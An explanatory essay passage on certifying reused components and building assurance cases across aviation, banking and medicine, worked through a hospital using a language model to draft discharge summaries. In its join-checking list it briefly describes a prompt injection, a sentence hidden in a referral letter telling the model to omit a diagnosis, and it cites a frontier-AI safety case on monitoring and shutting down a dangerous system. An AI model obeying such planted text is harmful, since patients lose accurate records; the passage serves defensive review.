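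Common Criteria, an international standard, covers a wide range of security products. A protection profile lists the requirements for one type of product, such as passport chips, so that different buyers can ask for the same thing. The maker of a product writes a security target, which states the threats the product resists and the assumptions about where people will use it. The target for a server chip might assume that only trusted staff can reach the machine. A hospital that distrusts its provider would then know that the certificate doesn't cover physical attacks such as TEE.fail.

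Common Criteria also has a procedure for combining evaluated parts. Suppose a database relies on the operating system to keep users' files apart. In a composed evaluation, the database's maker lists everything the database needs from the operating system, and the evaluator checks whether the operating system's own evaluation covered it. If the database uses a function that nobody evaluated, the evaluator can't rely on the operating system's certificate for that function. Smart card makers use a related procedure. One laboratory evaluates the chip, and another evaluates the card's software, using the first laboratory's results and the chip maker's instructions for safe use.

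When many industries accept the same certified part, they also share its faults. In 2017, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that a software library in Infineon's security chips generated weak encryption keys. Some of the chips had Common Criteria certificates, and manufacturers had built them into laptops, login tokens and identity cards. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

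### Safety evidence with conditions attached

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems. Other standards, such as IEC 61511 for chemical plants and ISO 26262 for road vehicles, adapt it to particular industries. An assessor can approve a pressure sensor under IEC 61508, and the maker then sells it with a safety manual that lists its failure rates, limits and the conditions the buyer has to meet. Engineers in a refinery and a factory can both use that assessment, but each has to show that their own installation meets the conditions.

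The IEC 61508 family doesn't provide a common standard for the aircraft, the bank and the hospital. Aircraft software usually follows DO-178C, which was developed separately, and medical devices have their own standards. IEC 61508 doesn't deal with harms like a wrongly refused loan.

Suppliers to the car industry often develop a part before they know which car it will go into. ISO 26262 calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier assumes a set of requirements, develops the part to meet them and writes them down for the car maker. Suppose the supplier of a camera chip assumes other software will detect a frozen picture within 100 milliseconds. A car maker whose software takes 300 milliseconds can't rely on the chip's safety evidence until it speeds up the software or the supplier changes the chip.

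The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004) sets out a similar procedure for aircraft in more detail. It is voluntary, and the FAA still lists it as active. For each objective in the aviation software standard, the developer of a component, such as an operating system or a software library, records whether the component gets full, partial or no credit, on what assumptions, and what work remains for the integrator, the company that builds the component into a larger system. The component gets full credit only if the integrator has nothing left to do except confirm the assumptions. If the developer assumed one compiler and the integrator uses another, the integrator loses the credit for every objective that depends on the compiler.

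Some work nearly always remains for the integrator, who has to measure timing and memory use on the actual computer, test the hardware and software together, and analyse how data pass between the component and the rest of the system. The developer usually can't show that the component's requirements fit those of the aircraft, because it doesn't know the aircraft.

The FAA writes an acceptance letter only after it has approved a product that contains the component. The next project can reuse the unchanged component within the letter's limits, and the FAA doesn't have to review the component's data again unless new concerns arise. But the letter doesn't approve the component for any other aircraft, and each new integrator has to consider the component's safety and performance again. The developer keeps a list of the component's users and shares reports of problems in service. The developer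 may use an escrow arrangement to withhold source code from the integrator, as long as the FAA's inspectors can still read it. This resembles the confidential access that Brundage and colleagues want for auditors of AI companies.

### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up 39 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The same software had worked well on the rocket's predecessor, Ariane 4.

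One part of the program aligned the unit's sensors before lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers let this part run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode so that they could resume a briefly interrupted countdown without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software. As a result, the alignment program ran for about 40 seconds of Ariane 5's flight.

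During that time it calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number always stayed safely below this limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large to convert.

The engineers had known that such conversions could fail, and had identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. But the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the margin against that path.

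The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any error of this kind. The rocket's backup unit ran the same software and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the flight computer treated as measurements. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and the rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

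In the notation for contracts, the unit's software met

⟨the number is at most 32,767⟩ alignment program ⟨no conversion error⟩

on both rockets, but the assumption was false on Ariane 5. A perfect proof of this contract would not have saved the rocket unless someone had compared the assumption with the new flight path. The specification didn't mention this limit, although the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board thinks that every device critical to a mission should come with a list of such restrictions.

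A simulation with the real units could also have exposed the fault. The engineers had planned one, but in 1992 they decided to use simulated units instead, partly because they considered the real ones fully qualified. The Board accepts their technical reasons as valid but criticises them for assuming that earlier tests and flights were enough to qualify the units.

Today's procedures for reusable parts would require the developer to state the limit and the integrator to check it. That works only if the developer knows the program depends on the limit, so the Board also recommends searching the code for unstated assumptions and checking the range of every variable.

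### What happens when a part fails

*Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) argues that even a complete list of assumptions for normal operation isn't enough to certify a component separately. In normal operation, for example, Concorde's tyres affect the aircraft by carrying its weight along the runway and by giving off heat after they retract. But a tyre that bursts can pierce a fuel tank in the wing. Studying the tyre alone wouldn't reveal this hazard, which might not exist on another aircraft. Rushby concludes that, in general, regulators can't certify parts in isolation.

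Rushby considers a narrower version feasible for programs that share computers on one aircraft. Something outside the programs has to isolate them from one another, as seL4 did on the HACMS vehicles. He calls this partitioning. Even with partitioning, a failed program can send the others bad data or do its own job badly.

Each program also needs contracts that cover failures. The software for a thrust reverser may normally use data from the engine controller, but it has to do something safe if the data stop or become corrupt. Ariane 5's flight computer had no effective defence of this kind when another unit sent it diagnostic data.

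Rushby also wants proof that one failure doesn't cause worse ones. He assigns level 0 to normal operation and higher levels to more serious failures. If a component's own faults are at level *i* or below, and every component it interacts with delivers its guarantees at level *i* or better, then it must also deliver its own guarantees at level *i* or better. Suppose TaxiNet stops sending position estimates, a level 1 failure, and the steering program responds by braking, which is its own level 1 guarantee. This is acceptable unless braking overloads the shared computer and disables the position monitor, a level 2 failure.

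Rushby also advises against letting one component control another's progress. A program that waits for an acknowledgement from a failed program stops too. A hospital would have the same problem if it held back every draft summary until a proof of inference arrived, unless staff could write the summary another way when the proof service was down.

### Rules for machine learning

These procedures suit software whose behaviour engineers can trace back to written requirements. For learned components, the University of York published a general method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. Its six stages are defining the scope, setting requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and comes with a template for the corresponding part of the assurance case. The method starts from the system's safety requirements,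 so it needs a completed hazard analysis. Hospitals and aircraft makers can both use AMLAS, but it is guidance, and no regulator has to accept a case that follows it.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. A supplier could show its ISO/PAS 8800 evidence to an aviation authority, but the authority would still judge that evidence by aviation rules.

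The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. In August 2025, they were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting reports with use cases and an analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

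The EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) is writing regulations at the same time. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that could later apply across aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the framework to particular parts of aviation. EASA's latest concept paper also covers advanced automation, where the person responsible may be somewhere else or not present at all. An aircraft that taxied without a pilot on board would probably fall into that category.

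Before a general standard exists, EASA can certify a novel design under special conditions written for it. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, an AI system that detects other air traffic was a candidate for certification in early 2026. The next applicant may have to negotiate many of the special conditions again.

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new permission from the FDA before it makes a significant change to the device's software. Since 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan in advance. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks makers to describe the planned changes, explain how they will test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. Under a plan that allowed retraining on notes from new wards, for example, the maker could release a retrained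 model without new permission if it passed the agreed tests. A new medical purpose would need a new review.

The plan applies only to software that counts as a medical device. American law exempts some programs that handle records or help doctors make decisions, so the FDA may never review a tool that drafts discharge summaries. In England, two NHS standards apply to health software more broadly. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to produce a clinical safety case, and DCB0160 requires the organisation that uses the software to produce one for its own setting. The manufacturer and the hospital therefore divide the work much as a parts supplier and a carmaker do.

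Banks have guidance on managing model risk but no certificate. In April, the Federal Reserve and two other American agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaces guidance from 2011. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models.

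The new guidance describes validation as an assessment of a model's design, a comparison of its outputs with actual outcomes, and continued monitoring. A bank should also validate models it buys, even if the seller withholds the code, data and method. If it uses a model for a new purpose, it should consider further analysis. It should also assess the combined risk of models that share assumptions, data or methods, which seems wise given the flaw in Infineon's chips.

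The guidance covers the bank's scoring model but excludes generative AI, which the agencies consider new and quickly changing. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative ones. Larger British banks have had model-risk principles from their own supervisor since May 2024.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act combines general requirements with the laws of each sector. Its requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security, and how they apply depends on the system.

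The Act lists scoring individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so a European bank has to meet the requirements directly. As passed in 2024, the Act lets the provider of such a system assess its own compliance without an outside body. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Act divides products that already have safety laws into two groups. The requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in medical devices, toys and radio equipment, whose makers can include the new checks in existing procedures. For aircraft, cars and trains, the Act relies mainly on each sector's laws to adopt the requirements, which is why EASA is writing its own specifications. A discharge-summary tool comes under the medical-device rules only if its purpose makes it a device, and many low-risk devices are not high-risk under the Act.

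Harmonised standards are meant to turn the general requirements into something engineers can test. Once the European Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and released a draft on quality management for public comment in October 2025.

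EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules to give the standards bodies more time. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products.

According to Mondaq, systems already in service before these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that starts using a model in November 2027 could therefore keep it for years without meeting the requirements, and would have a reason not to improve it. A cryptographic commitment to the model file, published before the deadline, would at least let the supervisor check that the file has not changed.

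### What an assessor could accept now

No regulator has published a list of shared tools whose results it accepts. The table lists the most plausible uses under existing rules. It splits aviation into ordinary software and neural networks because the rules for them differ so much.

| System | Evidence from a shared tool | Rule it could support | What must be redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's ordinary software | A machine-checked proof of the steering code | DO-178C, its supplement on formal methods (DO-333) and the standard for qualifying tools (DO-330) | Confirm the proof's assumptions; test timing, memory and integration on the aircraft's computer |
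| Aircraft's neural network | A verifier's proof about a range of inputs | Special conditions agreed with the authority, until ED-324 and EASA's rules are ready | Justify the property, the input range and the verifier; test on images from the airports concerned |
| Credit scoring | A proof of training or a signed test report for the committed model | Model-risk guidance, as part of the bank's validation | Assess the design; compare scores with actual repayments; monitor the model in use |
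| Discharge summaries | An attestation of the serving program and signatures on the drafts | DCB0160, as supporting evidence in the hospital's safety case; FIPS 140-3 for the module that makes the signatures | Check who can touch the server; have physicians review drafts on the hospital's own notes |

The proof of the steering code has the clearest route to acceptance, because DO-333 describes when a proof can replace some tests. DO-330 comes close to a shared approval procedure for tools, since it is also intended for industries outside aviation. But qualification under DO-330 covers a stated use in a particular project, so a bank can't simply adopt a qualification from an aircraft project.

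Cryptographic proofs about AI models have no established route to acceptance in more than one sector. They don't appear in the Federal Reserve's guidance, the FAA's procedure for reusable software, the FDA's guidance on change plans or AMLAS. The AI Act mentions cryptographic methods in a recital as a way to prove where AI-generated content came from, but its requirements for high-risk systems don't refer to proofs of inference or training.

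Most of these rules don't prescribe a technique, so an assessor may still accept such a proof. It would be especially useful to a bank whose supplier hides the code and the data. But the bank's validator would have to justify the proof system, its soundness error and the checking software without an official standard to cite.

If NIST approved a zero-knowledge proof system, laboratories could test implementations of it, and a bank and a hospital could cite the same certificate. Each would still have to show that the statement being proved is the right one for its own assurance case.

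## Assembling the case and testing the joins

A hospital that wants a language model to draft discharge summaries has to join all its evidence into one assurance case. Suppose it chooses an open model with 32 billion parameters, and the provider serves the integer version so that Solberg's Sable system can prove that the model produced each draft. If the weights were secret, the hospital would have to rely on attestation and an auditor's re-runs instead. The case's main claim might be that, for adults on the medical wards, a summary that the model drafts and a physician signs is no more likely to harm the patient than one a physician writes alone.

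The case covers only patients whose notes and summary together fit in 16,384 tokens, or about 12,000 words, because Solberg tested nothing longer. Physicians write the other summaries themselves.

| Claim | Evidence | What it assumes | Who checks it | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A commitment to the weights, and hashes of the prompt, the medicine filter and the program that collects the notes | The list of parts is complete | An auditor, who recomputes them from the files | A setting that nobody listed |
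| Execution | A Sable proof for every draft | The cryptography and the checking software work | The hospital's own computer, before a physician sees the draft | Whether the program collected all the notes |
| History | 300 test cases from patients discharged after the hospital fixed the model and the prompt | The cases are a random sample of all discharges | An auditor who can see the discharge register | Whether they resemble next winter's patients |
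| Behaviour | A machine-checked proof that the filter blocks any medicine missing from the notes; a review of the 300 drafts for omissions | The filter recognises every medicine name; the reviewers know what matters | A proof checker for the filter, two physicians for the drafts | Omissions on which the physicians disagree |
| Fitness | A hazard analysis, and a three-month trial that follows patients after discharge | Physicians keep reading drafts as carefully as they did in the trial | The hospital's clinical safety officer | Rare harms, and what family doctors do with the summaries |

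The hospital doesn't know what data the developer trained the model on. But as in the bank's audit, the commitments come before the test cases, so those patients' final notes can't have influenced the model or the prompt.

Even if the reviewers find no dangerous omission in any of the 300 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (the 95% upper limit). At that rate, a hospital that produces 20 drafts a day would have 73 dangerous drafts a year for physicians to catch before they sign. After a year of good drafts, some physicians may sign without reading, so the hospital should keep measuring how often they correct a draft.

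### How much doubt is left

Suppose the reviewers settle on these figures, which are only illustrative:

- 2⁻⁴⁰ that a false proof passes
- 1% that the proofs and tests concern something other than the deployed system
- 5% that the test data are misleading
- 10% that the specification is the wrong one, so that a summary can obey every rule and still harm the patient

The argument needs all four parts to be right. By the union bound, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of the doubts, even if they depend on one another:

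2⁻⁴⁰ + 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.10 ≈ 0.16.

The proof system's error of 2⁻⁴⁰ is already about one in a trillion, so reducing it to 2⁻¹²⁸ would leave the total doubt at 16%. Replacing the proof with an attestation that the reviewers doubt by 1% would raise the total only to 17%. Halving the doubt about the specification would lower it to 11%, so the hospital should spend any further money on physicians who can say what a summary must contain.

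If the doubts are independent, the total doubt is 15.4%. Even if they aren't, it can't be below 10%, because the doubt about the specification alone is 10%.

But the sum includes only the listed doubts. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the term "side-claim" for the condition under which smaller claims together establish a larger one. Here the side-claim is that nothing else could make the argument fail. If the reviewers are only 90% sure of that, the limit on the total doubt rises to 26%.

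The 16% is also not the probability that a summary harms a patient. In a follow-up, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combine the two with the formula

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂,

where P is the confidence in the argument, R₁ the risk if the argument is right and R₂ the risk if it is wrong. Suppose one summary in 1,000 does serious harm if the argument is right and one in 50 if it is wrong. Then

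R = 0.84 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.02 = 0.004,

or four in 1,000. About four fifths of this risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

### Looking for reasons the case may fail

People who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed, and they notice supporting evidence more readily than problems. *Assurance 2.0* (Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, 2020), which sets out a method for writing and reviewing cases, therefore calls for a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument may be wrong. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone that is supposed to fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that the wind may be different higher up.

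In the hospital, a defeater might be that somebody filed another patient's blood test in the notes. The team can show that this doesn't happen, change the system so that it does no harm, or accept it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby permit residual doubts only if their combined risk is small. Ten unresolved warnings from a code analysis program might be acceptable, but not a hundred.

The search ends when the case is "indefeasible", which means the reviewers are confident that no credible new information would change their decision. Bloomfield and Rushby also expect near-complete understanding of how the system works, and nobody understands a language model with 32 billion parameters that well. The hospital could meet this standard for the filter and the program that collects the notes, but for the model it has to rely on tests and on the physician who signs.

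Teams often keep poor records of their defeaters. After reviewing 46 papers, Gohar and colleagues warn that this makes it easier to game an audit and to create false confidence. They propose a standard card for each defeater. One of the hospital's cards might record that a tester found a fault in version 3.1 of the notes program, which missed allergies that nurses had typed as free text. The card would rate the fault as severe and describe the repair, blocking the draft if the allergy field is empty. It would also state the remaining risk that the field is filled in but out of date, and say that any update to the records system reopens the question. Gohar and colleagues have applied the cards to two example systems but haven't yet studied how practitioners use them.

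Language models can produce defeaters in large numbers. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) tries to automate their assessment, using 171 that Viger and colleagues generated for two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. People had to assess each of those individually. Until automated assessment is reliable, generating more defeaters mostly adds work for reviewers.

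### The dispute over numbers

Many engineers distrust figures like 16%. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with people who work on assurance cases, some of whom doubted that a number could capture such a nuanced judgement. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway at NASA examined 12 methods of calculating confidence and found that each could give implausible results. For instance, some methods average the confidence in the parts. If 19 parts have a confidence of 95% and one has 5%, the average is 90.5%, although the patient's safety may depend on the weak part.

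Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the order of review in their method avoids this problem. Reviewers first check the logic, then deal with the defeaters, and only then assign numbers. They would reject a part with 5% confidence before anyone calculated an average.

Bloomfield and Rushby have given up the sum of doubts as a general method because it becomes useless in a large case. For example, the doubts in a hundred claims, at 1% each, add up to 100%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem with only three claims, about a plan for taking a dangerous AI system out of service within a week. The paper gives 48% confidence that monitoring would detect a new kind of attack in time, 81% that the developer would then revise the safety case in time, and 56% that the system would then go offline in time. The corresponding doubts add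 up to 115%, so the sum guarantees nothing. Multiplying the three confidences gives 22%, which is the right calculation here because each step depends on the ones before it.

Bloomfield and Rushby's new method uses different formulas for different kinds of argument. When two independent kinds of evidence support the same claim, for example, it multiplies the doubts, so doubts of 5% and 10% become 0.5%. For the hospital's four doubts, adding them is still appropriate, because the argument depends on every part and nobody knows how the doubts are related.

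An older alternative counts defeaters instead of using probabilities. If the team has resolved 18 of 20, the case scores 18|20. Diemert and colleagues note that this doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. A team that identified only two defeaters and resolved both would have none left to resolve, even though its search probably wasn't thorough.

Bloomfield and Rushby recall problems with both verbal and numerical estimates. American officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion took "fair chance" to mean different things. NASA's managers relied on reassuring risk figures before the Challenger disaster, although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

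Numbers seem most useful for deciding where to look next. The hospital's calculation shows that a better proof would be a waste of money, and that conclusion would hold even if the estimates changed a lot. A pass mark of 20% would be a bad idea, because the 10% for the specification is somebody's opinion, and a team that wants approval can easily lower it to 5%.

### Checking the joins in order

A reviewer can check the joins by working through the following questions in order. The order matters because if the tested model isn't the one in service, the remaining answers may be about the wrong system.

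1. Is the tested model the served one? The commitment in the test report has to match the one in today's proofs. If they differ, or if the report gives only a product name, the join has failed. Brundage and colleagues make this check part of the second of their four audit levels. Ansari distinguishes the developer of a model from those who deploy it and those who fine-tune it. Any of them can break this join. A provider that fine-tunes the hospital's model might even improve the drafts, but the old test results would no longer apply.

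2. Does the proof concern this system and this version? As Ammann points out, people who didn't produce the proof need a good reason to believe that it does. The reviewer can change one word of a draft, attach the proof to another patient's notes, or present last month's prompt. If the verifier still accepts the proof, the proved statement leaves out something that it should include.

3. Do the assumptions of each part match the guarantees of the next? The reviewer lists both side by side and looks for assumptions with nothing next to them. The filter might assume generic medicine names, for example, while nurses type brand names. Differences in timing are easy to miss. If the program collects the notes at nine and a physician halves a dose at eleven, the draft at noon will give the old dose, and its proof will be valid.

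4. What happens after an update? Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions on which it depends and to lapse automatically when those change, but there is no consensus yet on how large a change has to be. In the hospital, new weights or a new prompt would require new tests, while a new list of medicines might require only a new check of the filter. A test report that is older than the version in service is a clear sign of failure.

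5. What happens to data, tools and prompts outside the proved boundary? If an allergy appears only in a scanned letter, it may never reach the model. If the model can consult a drug database, the proof doesn't show that the database was right. Someone could also hide a sentence in a referral letter that tells the model to leave out a diagnosis. The proof would be valid, because the model really did write that draft. The reviewer can invent a patient for each of these problems and run the whole system. The join has failed if the error reaches the draft and no check raises an alarm.

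A reviewer can apply these tests without rebuilding the case. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, the developers write the case and the assessors review it, but assessors who have doubts may commission an independent analysis.

### Passing evidence between organisations

By choosing an open model, the hospital avoids a problem that most buyers of leading models face. The developer of a closed model wouldn't hand over the weights, and the hospital couldn't simply hand over patients' notes. An auditor would also have to keep its tests secret from the developer.

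More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed this problem in May at a workshop on verifying AI development, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, presented audits in which the developer doesn't share its model and the auditor doesn't share its tests. In one such arrangement, both encrypt their material and send it to a protected area on a chip. Attestation shows them that the program running there is the one they agreed on, and the program releases only the result, such as the share of drafts that omit an allergy.

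Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined has tested its software with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on protected Nvidia chips, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. The workshop report adds that today's protected hardware is usually unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

Simpler arrangements already work in other industries. When one company considers buying another, a separate team may study the confidential files in a "clean room", a closed physical or digital space. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors work in similar conditions, on the developer's premises or on monitored computers. They also want random samples of the developer's logs and protection for employees who report omissions, because the developer could still hide unfavourable files. If a company refuses access without good reason, they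 say, the auditor should draw adverse conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that their lowest level of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the next level $1 million or more. A single hospital would be unlikely to pay that for discharge summaries, but a national health service could commission one audit for all its hospitals. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audits into public purchasing rules, with particularly strong requirements for health and defence.

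Other hospitals can use such an audit only if the audit report includes the commitment to the model, the tested configuration, the scope of the tests and the conditions under which the findings lapse. Each hospital can then compare the commitment with its own proofs or attestations. The workshop's participants paid particular attention to proving which model is running, which the workshop report considers both commercially useful and feasible with current methods. They also discussed sensors that measure a data centre's power consumption, which reveal roughly what kind of work the chips are doing but very little about the model. That may be enough for rival countries that want to monitor each other, but a hospital needs to know much more about the model it uses.

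### One flaw in every sector

A hospital, a bank and an aircraft maker can all use the same hash function, proof checker or operating-system kernel. If someone finds a serious flaw in a part they share, all three assurance cases may fail on the same day.

This has happened with ordinary software. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the cryptographic library OpenSSL that let attackers read parts of a server's memory. About half a million websites with trusted certificates were vulnerable. Attackers used the flaw to take about 900 social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency, and security experts linked it to the theft of 4.5 million patients' data from an American hospital company.

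Supporters of sharing argue that a common part gets more scrutiny than separate ones. After Heartbleed, large technology companies paid for full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit, which no hospital would have done for a library of its own. Every sector can also reuse the proof of the seL4 kernel. When someone finds a flaw in a shared part, one repair serves everybody.

But wide use doesn't guarantee careful inspection. Heartbleed had been in published code for two years, and a few overworked people maintained the library. Even heavily scrutinised software has many flaws. As the workshop report notes, Anthropic said this year that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. This is evidence both for and against sharing software, because the same search can now find flaws for everyone who shares it, including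 attackers.

Separate components may also fail together because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 people independently wrote programs to the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

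Suppose aviation, banking and medicine each have their own proof checker, and each checker has a 1% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. On average, flaws affect 0.03 sectors a year. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three sectors are affected in the same year is one in a million. Now suppose the sectors share one checker, and better scrutiny lowers the chance of a serious flaw to 0.1%. The average falls to 0.003 sectors a year, but the chance that all three are affected in the same year rises to one in 1,000.

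The shared checker is clearly better for a single hospital. A government might prefer separate checkers, because if hospitals and banks had to stop using their systems in the same week, the harm could be much greater than from two separate failures. Sharing still seems right for parts as hard to build as a proof checker or a kernel, provided each sector can manage for a while without them.

Arguments can spread errors in the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend assembling much of a case from reusable pieces of argument, ideally ones already certified. If such a piece wrongly assumes that a certain kind of test finds all unreachable code, every case that uses it has the same gap. Each case should therefore list the shared parts and arguments it uses, with their versions, so that reviewers can tell which cases to review again after a warning about one of them.
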